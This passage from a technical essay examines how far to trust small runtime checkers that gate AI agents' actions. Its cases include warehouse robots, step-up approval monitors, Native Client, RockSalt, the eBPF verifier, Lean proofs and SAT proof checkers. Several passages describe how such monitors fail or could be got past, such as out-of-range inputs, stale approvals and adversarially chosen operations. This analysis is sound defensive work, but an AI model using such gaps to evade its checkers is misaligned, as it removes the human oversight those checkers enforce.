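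Each moving robot uses one unit of battery, but the shared next-state function *f* subtracts only one unit when both robots move. If both move with one unit left, *f* predicts a level of 0, but the real level would be −1. A test program that calls *f* makes the same prediction, so it misses the error. A separate reference that subtracts one unit for each moving robot exposes it.

A checker can wrongly accept a move when its input lies outside the reachable states, and the enumeration never tests such inputs. Rows in the model run from 0 at the top to 2 at the bottom. A robot is in row 0, just to the left of a hazard, but a faulty sensor reports its row as −1. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so when the robot proposes to move right, the checker looks up a cell in the bottom row, finds no hazard and accepts. No checker can detect every wrong reading, but this one could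 have rejected a row that does not exist.

| Defect | Reference shares the checker's functions | Reference written separately | What else would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery limit of −1 | Missed | Caught | A test with an empty battery and a hand-worked answer |
| Collision test for two robots only | Missed | Missed | A model with three robots |
| Unsigned counter in the C version | Missed | Missed | Enumeration of the C version with a separate reference |
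| Next-state function undercharges the battery | Missed | Caught | Measurements on real robots |
| Row of −1 accepted | Missed | Missed | Tests with malformed inputs |

The enumeration catches two of the five defects when the reference is written separately, and none when it uses shared functions. These proportions mean little because they depend on which defects one invents. The three remaining defects need different remedies. A larger model would expose the defect in the collision test but not the other two. Running the enumeration on the C version would expose the counter defect, but would still never supply the row of −1 needed to expose the third.

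### Checkers that remember

Many rules for AI agents concern the past, so their checkers need memory. Testing such a checker exhaustively requires enumerating histories instead of single states, as Angelo Ferrando did for the monitor in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. Ferrando compared the monitor with an evaluator written as a separate program, which avoids the problem of shared functions.

The 1,554 histories were too short for an approval to expire or to test the monitor's other time limit, which requires a checkpoint at most three steps before the repair. A monitor that ignored both limits would therefore have passed all 5,910 comparisons. In the 35 extra cases, the approval was one to eight steps old and the checkpoint was one to five steps old, and the monitor permitted the repair exactly when both were recent enough.

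Approvals last six steps, so the shortest history in which one can become too old has eight events. There are about two million histories of up to that length, which a computer could probably check easily. Checking them all would not prove anything about longer histories unless the engineer also knew that the monitor's verdict depends only on the last seven events. The written rule has this property, but whether the code has it depends on what the code stores.

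Ferrando also points out that the monitor measures time by counting the events it receives. If an engineer configures the system to discard diagnostic events, an old approval will look more recent than it is. In the enumeration, the six kinds of event were passed directly to the monitor, so it could not have revealed a mistake in that configuration.

### Unbounded proofs of a model

An unbounded proof would not fully solve these problems, because they don't come only from small models and short histories. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) give unbounded proofs in *Approve What, Exactly?*, but a gap between the model and the code remains. They built a checker for *step-up authorization*, in which an agent must get a person's approval before doing anything consequential. The checker turns the agent's request into a standard description and displays it as a card on the user's phone.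 If the user approves, the phone signs a digest, a short fingerprint of the description. The checker then carries out the action it has stored, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

The researchers modelled this protocol in Tamarin, with unlimited sessions and an agent that can send any message. The main result is that if an action takes place, the user approved that exact action beforehand. This result depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the card, not the agent's explanation; only the phone's owner can register its first key; and the page on the phone shows the card that matches what the phone signs. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. They stated 53 lemmas about their own design and several weaker designs, and Tamarin's verdict matched their prediction on every one, including those they expected to fail.

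The model also assumes that two different actions never produce the same card. Otherwise, a user could approve a card for a $10 payment and unwittingly authorise a payment of $10,000. In the real checker, this property depends on code that formats text, within a program of about 5,600 lines of Python. The researchers check for it with a *property test*, which generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. Such a test can miss a rare pair of actions that produce the same card. The card also displays the digest, so unless the test ignores that line, it could count two cards as different when everything a person would actually read is the same.

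Other parts of the proof depend on the code in similar ways. Tamarin proves, without any of the three hypotheses, that no approval is good for more than one action. But each step in a Tamarin model happens all at once. In the Python program, two requests can arrive at nearly the same time, and the program must mark the approval as used before it processes the second. Kodathala and colleagues designed the program to do this, but the Tamarin proof does not show that the code does.

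One of their simulated users has the shared-reference problem. It decides whether to approve an action by comparing the card with the checker's own rendering of the action that the task calls for. If the rendering code left out a field, the field would be missing from both cards and the simulated user would not notice. They call this test "circular" and treat its results as an upper limit on what a person could do. They also disclose that they ran one set of attacks against an earlier revision of the checker than the one in their main experiments, although that revision already included the defences under test.

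In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) distinguishes the model from the code more explicitly. Khan's checker, written in Rust, must approve each outside effect of an agent, such as a payment, before it happens. The verification, which includes proofs for any number of agent runs and a TLC search of up to 75 million states, covers only a model of the checker's core. To connect the model to the Rust program, Khan ran about 12 million operations through both and found no differences. Khan describes this test as "not a mechanized refinement proof", which would be a machine-checked proof that the code does only what the model allows.

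Verifying the model improved the code by exposing two bugs, one of which let an action awaiting approval in one run overwrite an action from another run that used the same identifier. The 12 million operations are also substantial evidence. If they were independent random draws, finding no difference would put the rate of disagreement below about one in four million, with 95% confidence. But that rate applies only to operations chosen the way the test program chooses them, and an agent trying to get past the checker will choose its own.

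## Whether small size and speed are reasons for trust

Tests such as Khan's cannot rule out an error in a checker's code, and designers often answer the remaining doubt by pointing out how little code there is. Rovai, for example, recommends a small, fast gate, and his own has 31 lines. Anderson wanted a small reference monitor too, but so that people could analyse and test it. To count as a reason for trust in itself, small size needs three premises:

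1. A person can read all of a short program.
2. A person who reads all of it will find its errors.
3. The program's behaviour depends only on the lines in the count.

### What a full reading finds

A person can read 31 lines of code, and with patience a thousand, but it is harder to establish whether they will find the errors. Blockchains provide some evidence. Several use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which in this setting are short certificates that a long computation was carried out correctly. An untrusted program produces the certificate, and a small verifier accepts or rejects it, much as a checker accepts or rejects a proposer's actions. *The Ouroboros of ZK*, by Firsov and Livshits, lists four such verifiers in production, with between 948 and 1,835 lines of code. It also lists three serious verifier vulnerabilities from 2021 to 2023, at least one of which let forged proofs through.

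In November 2023, auditors from the security firm OpenZeppelin found a critical vulnerability in Linea's verifier, the shortest of the four. The verifier should have computed a random-looking number from all the relevant data in the exchange, but its code left some out. So auditors can find a subtle error in a short checker by reading all of it. But the programmers had presumably read the code too and missed the error, and we can't learn from an audit report how many errors the auditors missed.

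The Linea error was an omission, which is hard to find by reading because there is no wrong line to notice. A reviewer could confirm that Rovai's code matched his three invariants perfectly and still miss that the invariants allowed two robots to swap places.

A short program is less likely to contain an error than a long one, even before anyone reads it. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers leave an average of one error per 100 lines and that the errors fall at random. Then a 31-line program has about a 73% chance of containing no errors, while a 600-line program has about one chance in 400. But 73% is not much assurance when the checker is the only barrier between an agent and irreversible harm, and a checker may also be short because its author forgot something it needed.

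### What 31 lines of Python rest on

The count of 31 lines leaves out most of the code that determines what those lines do. An interpreter, usually CPython, translates the Python source into simpler instructions and executes them. CPython consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C, and it depends on the compiler that built it, the C library, the operating system and the processor. Every module the checker imports adds more code.

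Errors in the interpreter are probably a minor worry for a checker that only compares and subtracts small integers, because millions of programs use those operations every day. Other code in the same process is a bigger worry. In Python, any part of a running program can replace a function defined elsewhere in it, and the meaning of "==" depends on the types of the values being compared. If the agent's code shares a process with the checker, it can therefore change how the checker behaves. Running the checker in a separate process that accepts only plain data removes most of this dependence, but the code that parses the data then becomes part of the trusted base.

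A checker also depends on data that isn't counted as code. If the warehouse map puts a hazard in the wrong cell, the checker can let a robot drive into the hazard even when all 31 of its lines are correct.

### Native Client and RockSalt

Google's Native Client let web pages run machine code in the Chrome browser at nearly full speed. Since the code could come from any website, a checker called the validator examined each program before it ran. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a hand-written validator of fewer than 600 C statements, "small enough to permit thorough review and testing". It checked about 30 megabytes of code per second, so users would hardly notice the delay compared with the download time.

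The main difficulty was that instructions for x86 processors vary in length, up to 15 bytes. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the same bytes as different instructions, which the validator may never have examined. Native Client therefore imposed rules on the layout of the code:

- No instruction may cross the boundary between two 32-byte blocks.
- Before a jump to an address that the program has computed, the program must round the address down to a multiple of 32.
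- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction that the validator has examined.

The validator also rejected dangerous instructions, such as direct calls to the operating system, and the processor's memory-segment hardware confined the program's reads and writes.

Yee and colleagues prove on paper that a program obeying these rules can never reach an unexamined instruction. A program could only get from an examined instruction to an unexamined one by running on to the next address, by a fixed jump or by a computed jump, and the rules exclude all three. The argument is short and convincing, but it covers only the design. It takes the length of each instruction as given, whereas the validator has to work out the length from the bytes. If the validator's code gets a length wrong, the proof no longer applies to that code.

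The known errors were in the code. Google's engineers tried every valid x86 instruction and altered test programs at random. These tests exposed "critical implementation defects" at first, but later exposed none. *Kudos for the first validated exploit!* (Chen, December 2008) announced that somebody outside Google had escaped the sandbox because the validator accepted a forbidden form of call. Google then held a public contest that drew more than 600 participants. The winning pair reported 12 valid issues, including vulnerabilities in the validator, according to Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009). Google concluded that the contest had revealed implementation errors but no fundamental flaw in the design.

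One of the prize-winners, Alex Radocea, was sure that many others had studied the code or attacked the system and found nothing wrong. If he was right, a reader's failure to find errors in a small checker is only weak evidence that it has none.

Greg Morrisett, listed as a judge in Google's *Security Contest Archive*, told The Register (2011) that Native Client had become "pretty robust", though he was particularly worried about security holes in the code verifier. He and Stephen McCamant had earlier devised the alignment technique that Native Client built on, and had given a machine-checked proof that it worked for seven x86 instructions. They had not proved their checker correct, and two other researchers later found several bugs in its instruction decoder.

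*RockSalt* (Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, 2012) presents a replacement for Google's validator. The checker reads a program from the first byte and tries to match the code at each position with one of three patterns: a rounding instruction followed by a computed jump, a fixed jump, or a permitted instruction that does not jump. If nothing matches, it rejects the program. At the end, it confirms that every fixed jump's target and every 32-byte boundary is the start of an instruction. The researchers described the patterns in a readable notation, and a program written in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, turned them into tables that the checker uses for matching. The rest of the checker is about 80 lines of Coq, which they translated by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C.

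The Coq version has been proved sound, meaning that if it accepts a program and the browser loads that program with separate areas for code and data, the program will never access memory outside its data area or run anything outside its code area. The proof uses the same induction as for checkers in general, except that it counts a rounding instruction and its jump as a single step.

The theorem is about a model of the x86 processor that the researchers also had to write. To find mistakes in the model, they compared it with a real processor on more than 10 million executed instructions from compiled programs. These tests missed a wrong bit in one form of the MOV instruction because compilers seldom produce that form. The researchers found the mistake when they tried and failed to prove that no sequence of bytes can stand for two different instructions.

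| | Google's validator | RockSalt |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 600 C statements | About 80 lines of Coq or under 100 of C, plus generated tables |
| Time to check a program of about 200,000 lines | 0.90 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Proved | The layout rules, on paper | The Coq version and the tables, by machine |
| Only tested | The C code | The hand-translated C code |

The sizes are not quite comparable, because Google's count includes support for floating-point instructions and for identifying the processor, which RockSalt lacks. Line counts can also be misleading. RockSalt's largest table has 61 rows of 256 entries, or 15,616 numbers. Nobody could find a wrong entry by reading them, so confidence in the tables has to come from the proof.

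Most tests of the C version gave little evidence that it rejects unsafe code. Morrisett and colleagues confirmed that it agreed with Google's validator on more than two thousand small, automatically generated programs, but all of these came from Native Client's own compiler, which is designed to obey the rules. A checker that wrongly accepts unsafe code, the error that matters for safety, would pass nearly all such tests. Only a set of hand-made unsafe programs tested for that error.

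### The Linux eBPF verifier

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier has grown considerably since Linux adopted it in 2014 and is no longer small. eBPF loads small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor performance, and the verifier is the checker that decides whether each program may run. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody had comprehensively verified this checker, partly because it supports so many features and partly because developers change so much of it in every kernel release.

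The verifier must ensure, among other things, that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it may use. It cannot try every input, so it tracks which values each of the program's eleven registers (its variables) could hold. If a register holds a value between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. The verifier keeps four such ranges for each register, because the same bits can represent a signed or an unsigned number and a program can use all 64 bits or only the lower 32. It also keeps a *tristate number* for each register, which records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x), so 01x0 stands for 4 or 6.

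This tracking is sound if the recorded values always include every value the register could hold. If the verifier leaves one out, it may accept an unsafe memory access. Errors of this kind have led to vulnerabilities, including two from 2017 and 2020 that *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites.

Researchers have since verified much of this arithmetic. The 2021 paper verified the operations on tristate numbers and introduced a faster way to multiply them, which the kernel adopted. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) presents a more precise multiplication method, also now in the kernel, with a machine-checked proof of soundness. The verification tool Agni also covers the ranges. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports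 that Agni has proved the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations sound in kernel versions up to a pre-release of Linux 7.1.

Those proofs missed a class of errors that affected the kernel for more than three years. Suppose a register's range is 0 to 15, but its tristate number is 1111, so its value must be 15. The program then branches on whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated this as possible and began to examine the branch. It narrowed the range to 0 to 10, then raised the lower limit to 15 to agree with the tristate number. The verifier detected that the resulting range, 15 to 10, was invalid, reset it to all possible values, and continued examining a path that no run could take. If the code there looked unsafe, the verifier rejected a safe program.

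The soundness proofs didn't exclude this because of what they set out to prove. For a branch, they establish roughly the following:

> If a value fits the description before the branch and satisfies the branch's condition, then it fits the description after the branch.

When no value satisfies the condition, this statement is true whatever the verifier computes. The proofs were correct, but the verifier still had failures of completeness, which made it reject valid programs but not accept unsafe ones. In one incident, after a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs belonging to Cilium, a networking tool, and an entire cluster of computers lost connectivity.

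Kernel developers repaired such cases one at a time, with at least five patches between versions 6.17 and 7.0, in 2025 and 2026. Vishwanathan and colleagues propose a general remedy: test whether a register's five descriptions have any value in common, and abandon the branch if they do not. Comparing only the smallest and largest values can miss a conflict. For example, the tristate number x10x can be 4, 5, 12 or 13, so it has no value in common with the range 7 to 9, even though that range lies between 4 and 13. The researchers wrote a function, *tnum_step*, that finds the next value of a tristate number after a given one. For x10x, the next value after 7 is 12, which is past the end of the range.

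The kernel has merged *tnum_step*. In a modified kernel with the full test, the verifier handled all five patched cases correctly. It also gave the same verdict as the unmodified version on 5,563 test configurations and took 1.48% longer on average.

These proofs concern only how the verifier calculates with numbers, but its soundness also depends on how it tracks pointers and which paths it skips. The history also suggests why a small checker may not stay small. A simple verifier with one range per register could be sound, but it would reject many useful programs. Each complaint about a false rejection gives developers a reason to add code, and the new code can contain errors. A checker for AI agents will face the same pressure whenever it blocks something its users wanted.

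### Speed

A fast checker is no more likely to be correct than a slow one, since a checker could be very fast simply by accepting everything. Speed matters because complete mediation requires a check on every action, and people will try to bypass a slow checker. Yee and colleagues worried that a slow validator would discourage people from using Native Client. An earlier verified checker for ARM processors took about 2.5 hours to check a 300-instruction program, according to Morrisett and colleagues, whereas RockSalt checks about a million instructions per second.

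Most AI agents need far less speed than that. A language model commonly takes a second or more to choose an action, so a check that takes a millisecond, nearly 3,000 times as long as Rovai's, would hardly be noticeable.

Optimising a checker usually adds code that can be wrong. The invented warehouse checker that stored its past verdicts was faster, but it approved moves on an empty battery. The eBPF verifier uses a related shortcut. It records states it has already examined and skips a path when it reaches a matching state, so its soundness depends on what counts as a match. Vishwanathan and colleagues mention that developers have used AI coding agents to produce a version of *tnum_step* that needs less computation. The new code needs its own proof or a proof that it always returns the same result as the original.

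Designers can also give up some efficiency to make a checker simpler. Google's validator uses one bit per address to record where instructions start, while RockSalt uses a byte. This takes eight times as much memory, but it meant the researchers didn't have to prove facts about shifting and masking bits. RockSalt was still faster than Google's validator on the large test program.

### What small size makes possible

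Small size makes a thorough review feasible. OpenZeppelin's auditors could examine all of Linea's verifier, where they found a critical error, but nobody could examine a large neural network that thoroughly. A thorough review leaves fewer errors in the code, though it cannot show that none remain.

Small size also makes a proof practical, although the work depends on more than the checker's length. RockSalt's 80 lines required about 5,000 lines of definitions, including a processor model, and another 10,000 lines of proof. The code's organisation also mattered. Morrisett and colleagues "couldn't stomach the idea" of proving a hand-written x86 decoder correct, so they generated the tables from a description that was easier to reason about. Google's 600-statement checker was short enough to read, but it mixed decoding and policy so closely that even a careful reader would struggle to tell what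 it enforced.

A small part of a large checker can be quick to prove correct. *tnum_step* is about twenty lines long, and the Z3 solver confirmed in seconds that it returns the right answer for every 64-bit input. Testing could not cover all these inputs, since there are 3⁶⁴ tristate numbers and 2⁶⁴ starting points for each. Firsov and Livshits propose a proof for the whole 1,710-line verifier used by the zkSync Era blockchain. They chose the verifier because it is self-contained, whereas the program that produces the certificates is often "a monumental piece of engineering".

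Rovai's checker involves no processor model and no cryptography, so proving that its 31 lines enforce the three invariants should take far less work than RockSalt's proof did.

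## What a machine-checked proof of the checker adds

The proof for a warehouse checker is short enough to go through in full. In a simplified version of Lean's notation, the specification and the checker look like this:

```
def Safe (w : Warehouse) (s : State) : Prop :=
  (no two robots in s share a cell)
  ∧ (no robot in s stands in a hazard of w)
  ∧ 0 ≤ s.battery

def check (w : Warehouse) (s : State) (a : Action) (c : Certificate) : Bool :=
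  let t := next w s a
  c.claimedState == t
    && allDifferent t.positions
    && noneIn w.hazards t.positions
    && 0 ≤ t.battery
```

`Safe` is a mathematical statement about a state, and nobody runs it. `check` is a program that follows the same three steps as Rovai's checker, and *t* is the next state it computes. The warehouse *w* can have a map of any size, and `positions` is a list with one entry per robot, for any number of robots.

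The collision test works its way down that list:

```
def allDifferent : List Cell → Bool
  | []        => true
  | p :: rest => not (rest contains p) && allDifferent rest
```

An empty list passes. Otherwise, the first position, *p*, must not appear in the rest of the list, and the rest must pass the same test.

Soundness connects the program to the statement:

```
theorem check_sound (w s a c) :
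  check w s a c = true → Safe w (next w s a)
```

To prove it, suppose `check` returns true. The symbol && means "and", so *t* passed all the tests. The battery test is identical to the third invariant, and the hazard test goes through the robots one at a time. The collision test needs an induction on the length of the list. With no robots, there is nothing to prove. If the list starts with *p*, the first half of the test shows that no later robot is at *p*, and by the induction hypothesis no two later robots share a cell, so no two robots in the whole list do. The proof never uses the comparison with the certificate.

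A second theorem covers whole runs:

```
def step w s (a, c) :=
  if check w s a c then next w s a else s

theorem always_safe (w s proposals) :
  Safe w s → Safe w (run w s proposals)
```

`run` applies `step` to each proposal in turn. The proof is the usual induction for a sound checker. `check_sound` covers each accepted proposal, and a rejected proposal does not change the state. Neither proof depends on having nine cells or two robots, so both theorems hold for any grid and any number of robots.

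To apply them to a real warehouse, an engineer still needs the premises that any runtime checker depends on, which Lean cannot check:

- complete mediation
- a true current state *s*
- a correct `next`, and rejected actions that really do leave everything as it was

If `next` undercharges the battery, for instance, both theorems are still true and the robots still run out of power.

### Why such a short proof is worth having

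The proof is short because the checker tests the invariants directly on the state that the action would produce. The theorem nearly restates the code, so for this checker there is some force in the objection that anyone who reads the code can see that the theorem is true. But people also thought they could see that Google's validator was right, and a collision test that compares only the first two robots looks fine to someone picturing two robots. In Lean, the induction would fail at the third robot, and the programmer would have to find out why.

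Enumeration can also expose that mistake if the model has three robots, but it does not show what happens with four. Cook et al. make the same contrast in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, where they say that a machine-checked proof establishes a property for all inputs. They call the guarantee "permanent", which is true of any one version of the code. The library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, so the practical benefit is that a computer can check the proofs again after every change. The theorem `check_sound` refers to the function `check` by name, and Lean can compile that same function into a program. If an edit to `check` breaks the proof, Lean reports an error.

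Completeness takes little more effort. If the next state is safe and the certificate describes it truthfully, then each test in `check` returns true.

However, a proof cannot correct the specification. The counts that Tesseract Academy published exactly fit one layout: the hazard is in the centre, the robots start in opposite corners with six units of battery, each move uses one unit, standing still uses none, and neighbouring robots may swap places. In that layout, eight of the 504 admitted actions would be swaps, in which real robots would collide. If the model forbade swaps, the same layout would have 90 reachable states instead of 96. The theorem `check_sound` would still hold for this checker, because `Safe` has no condition on swaps.

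### Safe states with no safe action

Soundness also does not rule out the system getting stuck. Suppose a single robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end. Unlike in the warehouse above, each step uses one unit of battery even if the robot stands still, because its computer and sensors stay on. At zero on the battery scale, the robot still has the reserve it needs for its brakes and radio.

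If the robot is three cells from the charger with the battery at zero, its state is safe according to the specification. But moving or waiting would take the battery to −1, so a sound checker must reject every proposal. In the Lean model, a rejected action leaves the battery at zero. The real robot keeps using power, and a moment later its battery is below the reserve. The theorem `always_safe` is still true of the model, but it no longer describes this robot, whose state changes even when an action is rejected.

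With two units of battery left and three cells to go, the robot can no longer reach the charger. It still has safe actions for two more steps, and the checker approves them because it checks only one step ahead.

An engineer who explores all the states of a short corridor can find dead ends by listing the states in which every action is unsafe, then work backwards to the states from which the robot can no longer avoid them. The engineer has to include this search explicitly. An enumeration that only compares verdicts would give the corridor checker a perfect score, because rejecting every action is correct in a dead end. Rovai's robots should always have a safe action if they can stand still without penalty, as the published counts suggest.

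A stronger invariant fixes this by requiring the battery to hold at least as many units as there are cells between the robot and the charger. From any state that satisfies this, the robot can move one cell closer, which reduces both numbers by one and keeps the invariant true. This argument works for corridors of any length, and Lean could check it. So exploring a small system can show a designer which invariant is missing, and a proof can then show that the repaired rule holds for all sizes.

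The argument is harder with several robots, because another robot may be in the way. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a checker that gives each robot its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of permitted actions must be safe. The paper gives an example from RWARE, a simulated warehouse used for research, in which an empty robot is queued in front of one carrying a requested shelf. The two could clear the queue by acting together, but each action by the empty robot would be unsafe in combination with some action by the other. The checker can therefore leave the empty robot with no permitted actions even when a safe joint action exists. Rovai's checker avoids this particular problem by judging joint actions.

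*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) handles dead ends with a recovery plan. If normal planning fails, one robot at a time moves to its goal while the rest wait on a reserved network of paths. The paper proves that the robots stay safe and complete their goals, but the proof takes the runtime checks "to be correct as implemented". A machine-checked proof of the checker would justify that assumption. The paper's argument would still be needed to show that the robots can reach their goals, because a sound checker alone doesn't guarantee that they have a way forward.

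### Model, source code and machine code

The value of a checker proof also depends on which program it covers. If the Lean version is only a model and a programmer writes the real checker by hand in C, the theorem does not cover the C program. RockSalt had this gap, and testing could only narrow it. In Lean the battery level is an ordinary integer, so it can be −1, and `check` rejects that value. The C programmer can still use an unsigned counter that wraps around below zero, and the Lean proof will not reveal the error.

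A proof about the source code would catch the wrapping counter. Verus verifies programs written in Rust, Dafny verifies programs in its own language, and SPARK verifies programs in a subset of Ada. The programmer gives each function a contract, with *preconditions* that must hold when it is called and *postconditions* that it must guarantee, and the verifier passes the resulting formulas to a solver. An unsigned 32-bit integer cannot hold −1, so Verus rejects the subtraction unless it can prove that enough battery is left. Similarly, AdaCore's *Proving the Correctness of GNAT Light Runtime Library* describes a division routine whose precondition requires the quotient and remainder to fit in the machine's integer type. Wrapping an unsigned number is legal in C, so a verifier may accept the subtraction and catch the mistake only if a postcondition states that the new level equals the old one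 minus the units used.

Another approach is to write the checker in a proof assistant, prove it correct there, and have a tool, rather than a programmer, translate it into an ordinary programming language. If the translation keeps integers unbounded, the battery counter never wraps. But the translator and the compiler are then part of the trusted base. Korkut, Stark and Appel (2025), in *A Verified Foreign Function Interface between Coq and C*, point out that Coq programs translated into OCaml rely on a compiler, runtime system and garbage collector that nobody has proved correct.

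A verified compiler extends a proof about source code to the machine code. CompCert compiles almost all of C, and its developers used a proof assistant to prove that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. Such a compiler would not catch the wrapping counter on its own, because it would translate the subtraction faithfully and the machine code would wrap as the C code does.

With CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML, developers can prove and compile a program without leaving the theorem prover, so the final theorem is about the binary file. *Covering the Last Mile in Trustworthy Automated Reasoning with CakeML* (Tan, 2024) explains that this removes the unverified translator, compiler and file-handling code from the trusted base. CakeML integers can be arbitrarily large, and the library that handles them has its own proof, so subtracting 1 from a battery level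 of 0 gives −1. Building this took a lot of work. The main repository held almost 700,000 lines of definitions and proofs by June 2024, and compiling the compiler with itself inside the prover took about 24 hours on a server.

### Checking a SAT solver's answer

The best measurements of proved checkers come from work on *SAT solvers*, which look for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true. Anyone can confirm the values a solver finds by substituting them into the formula, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no values to inspect. Bounded model checkers rely on this answer, and solvers sometimes get it wrong. Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva report in *Industrial-Strength Certified SAT Solving through Verified SAT Proof Checking* that one solver in a 2007 competition gave incorrect answers to several problems.

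Modern solvers therefore write out a proof, which a separate checker verifies. The solver corresponds to the proposer, and its proof to the certificate. This setting is easier than a warehouse in one important respect, because the input file alone determines whether a formula is satisfiable, so the theorem needs no premises about sensors or what robots will do next.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small unsatisfiable formula. It has four *clauses*, and a solution would have to make all of them true.

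1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

Whatever values *x* and *y* have, one clause is false. In LRAT, a common proof format, a solver can show this in two lines, if 1 stands for *x* and 2 for *y*:

```
5  1 0  1 2 0
6  0    5 3 4 0
```

Each line starts with a label for a new clause, then gives the clause itself, a 0 that marks its end, and the *hints*, which are the labels of the clauses that justify it.

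Line 5 adds the clause "*x*" with the hints 1 and 2. The checker tests the new clause by setting *x* to false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, and with those values both parts of clause 2 are false. This contradiction shows that *x* must be true, so the checker accepts the new clause.

Line 6 adds the empty clause, which can never be true because it has no parts. This time the checker has nothing to suppose. Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *y* true, and clause 4 is then false. The contradiction follows from the formula itself, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

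The checker never has to search, because the hints specify which clauses to use and in what order. This makes it much simpler than the solver, but it can still contain subtle mistakes. In a sound checker, a wrong hint can only lead to a rejection. Darbari and colleagues give an example of an unsound check from an older format, in which the checker combines two clauses by cancelling a variable that appears in one and is negated in the other. The clauses "*a* or not *b*" and "not *a* or *b*" are both true whenever *a* and *b* are equal. A checker that wrongly cancels both variables at once gets the empty clause and certifies a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable.

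Darbari and colleagues ruled out this mistake by proving their checker, SHRUTI, correct in Coq and translating it into OCaml. SHRUTI ran up to 32 times as fast as an earlier checker that worked inside a theorem prover. The team did not aim to prove the whole program, and still had to trust Coq's translation tool and some hand-written code for reading files.

*cake_lpr*, written in CakeML, closes most of that gap. According to its main theorem, if the program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the file named on the command line contains an unsatisfiable formula. The program may still run out of memory and fail to give an answer. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* explains that the theorem still depends on the formal definitions of the input format and of satisfiability, a model of how the processor and operating system behave, and the theorem prover, HOL4. The organisers of the annual SAT competitions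 use cake_lpr to audit solvers' answers.

Many solvers write DRAT proofs, which lack the hints cake_lpr needs, so a separate tool has to add them. Tan notes that this tool can stay unverified because cake_lpr checks its output. VeriPB, a checker for proofs about a richer kind of constraint, also rewrites a proof into a more restricted format, which a CakeML program then checks. Designers of action checkers could likewise use complicated code to prepare evidence for a small proved checker without adding that code to the trusted base.

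### Checkers written and proved by AI agents

In a preprint from November 2026, Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet describes a set of such checkers for which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. The agents were mostly instances of Claude Opus 5.5. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs. The checkers cover SAT solvers, SMT solvers (which also handle arithmetic and similar theories), and answer-set solvers (which work on logical rules).

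For each proof format, the agents first wrote a specification, a checker and a soundness proof in Isabelle, which generated a slow reference checker from them. They then wrote a fast checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Having two checkers can help expose errors in either one, and when both are run, a false proof has to pass both. Only one chain of tools, for formulas about fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point numbers, has a single checker.

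The theorem for the fast LRAT checker begins with the bytes of the input file:

> accepted ⟹ there is a formula *f* such that parse(*b*) = *f* and *f* is unsatisfiable

*b* is the input, and *parse* is the function that turns bytes into a formula. Many checker proofs cover only what happens after unproved code has read the file, so a reading error could lead to a correct proof about the wrong formula. Here the agents also proved the parser correct against a reviewed description of the file format.

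The fast LRAT checker has 7,677 lines of Rust, including the proofs, but the Isabelle specification that a person has to review is 26 lines long. The copy of that specification for Verus adds 276 lines, and 434 lines of input and output code remain trusted. A designer who has a proof can therefore use a longer and faster checker, as long as the specification stays readable. To argue that a checker deserves trust because it has only 31 lines is to confuse the length of the checker with the length of the specification.

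Verus relies on the solver z3, and Philipp did not want to trust solvers. So the agents modified z3 to write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer, and used the new checkers to check every answer that Verus had needed to verify the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. All 3,726 queries passed in 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for the original verification. Using only the fast checkers to check their own verification would have been circular, but every query also had to pass a checker generated from Isabelle, which does not depend on Verus. The certificates show that z3's answers were correct, but not that Verus generated the right queries. Philipp knows of three errors in this version of Verus that let it accept false claims, although the checkers use none of the constructs involved.

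### Defects in existing checkers

The agents also compared the new checkers with tools that other researchers use, and found that three existing proof checkers accept false proofs.

*lrat-check*, which comes with the checker drat-trim, accepts an empty clause even if its hints do not lead to a contradiction or it has no hints. For example, it certifies the clauses "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *y*" as unsatisfiable, although setting *y* to true satisfies both. The comparison revealed 229 such cases, and somebody else had already reported the defect.

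*lrat-trim* 0.2.0 mishandles a clause that is always true. Setting *x* to false satisfies both "*x* or not *x*" and "not *x*", but the program treats the first clause as if it forced a value and reports a contradiction.

The defect in drat-trim itself is in the code that reads numbers. In C, a number that starts with 0 is in base 8, so drat-trim reads −010 as −8. If one clause contains 8 and another contains −010, it treats the two clauses as contradictory, even though they are about different variables.

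Philipp reported the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainer of lrat-trim confirmed the problem in the last release and noted that the development version already rejects the false proof. The report about drat-trim had received no answer by then. All three programs do a narrow, well-specified job, and researchers had relied on them for years, so their defects are better evidence than invented examples would be that a short checker with a good reputation can be unsound.

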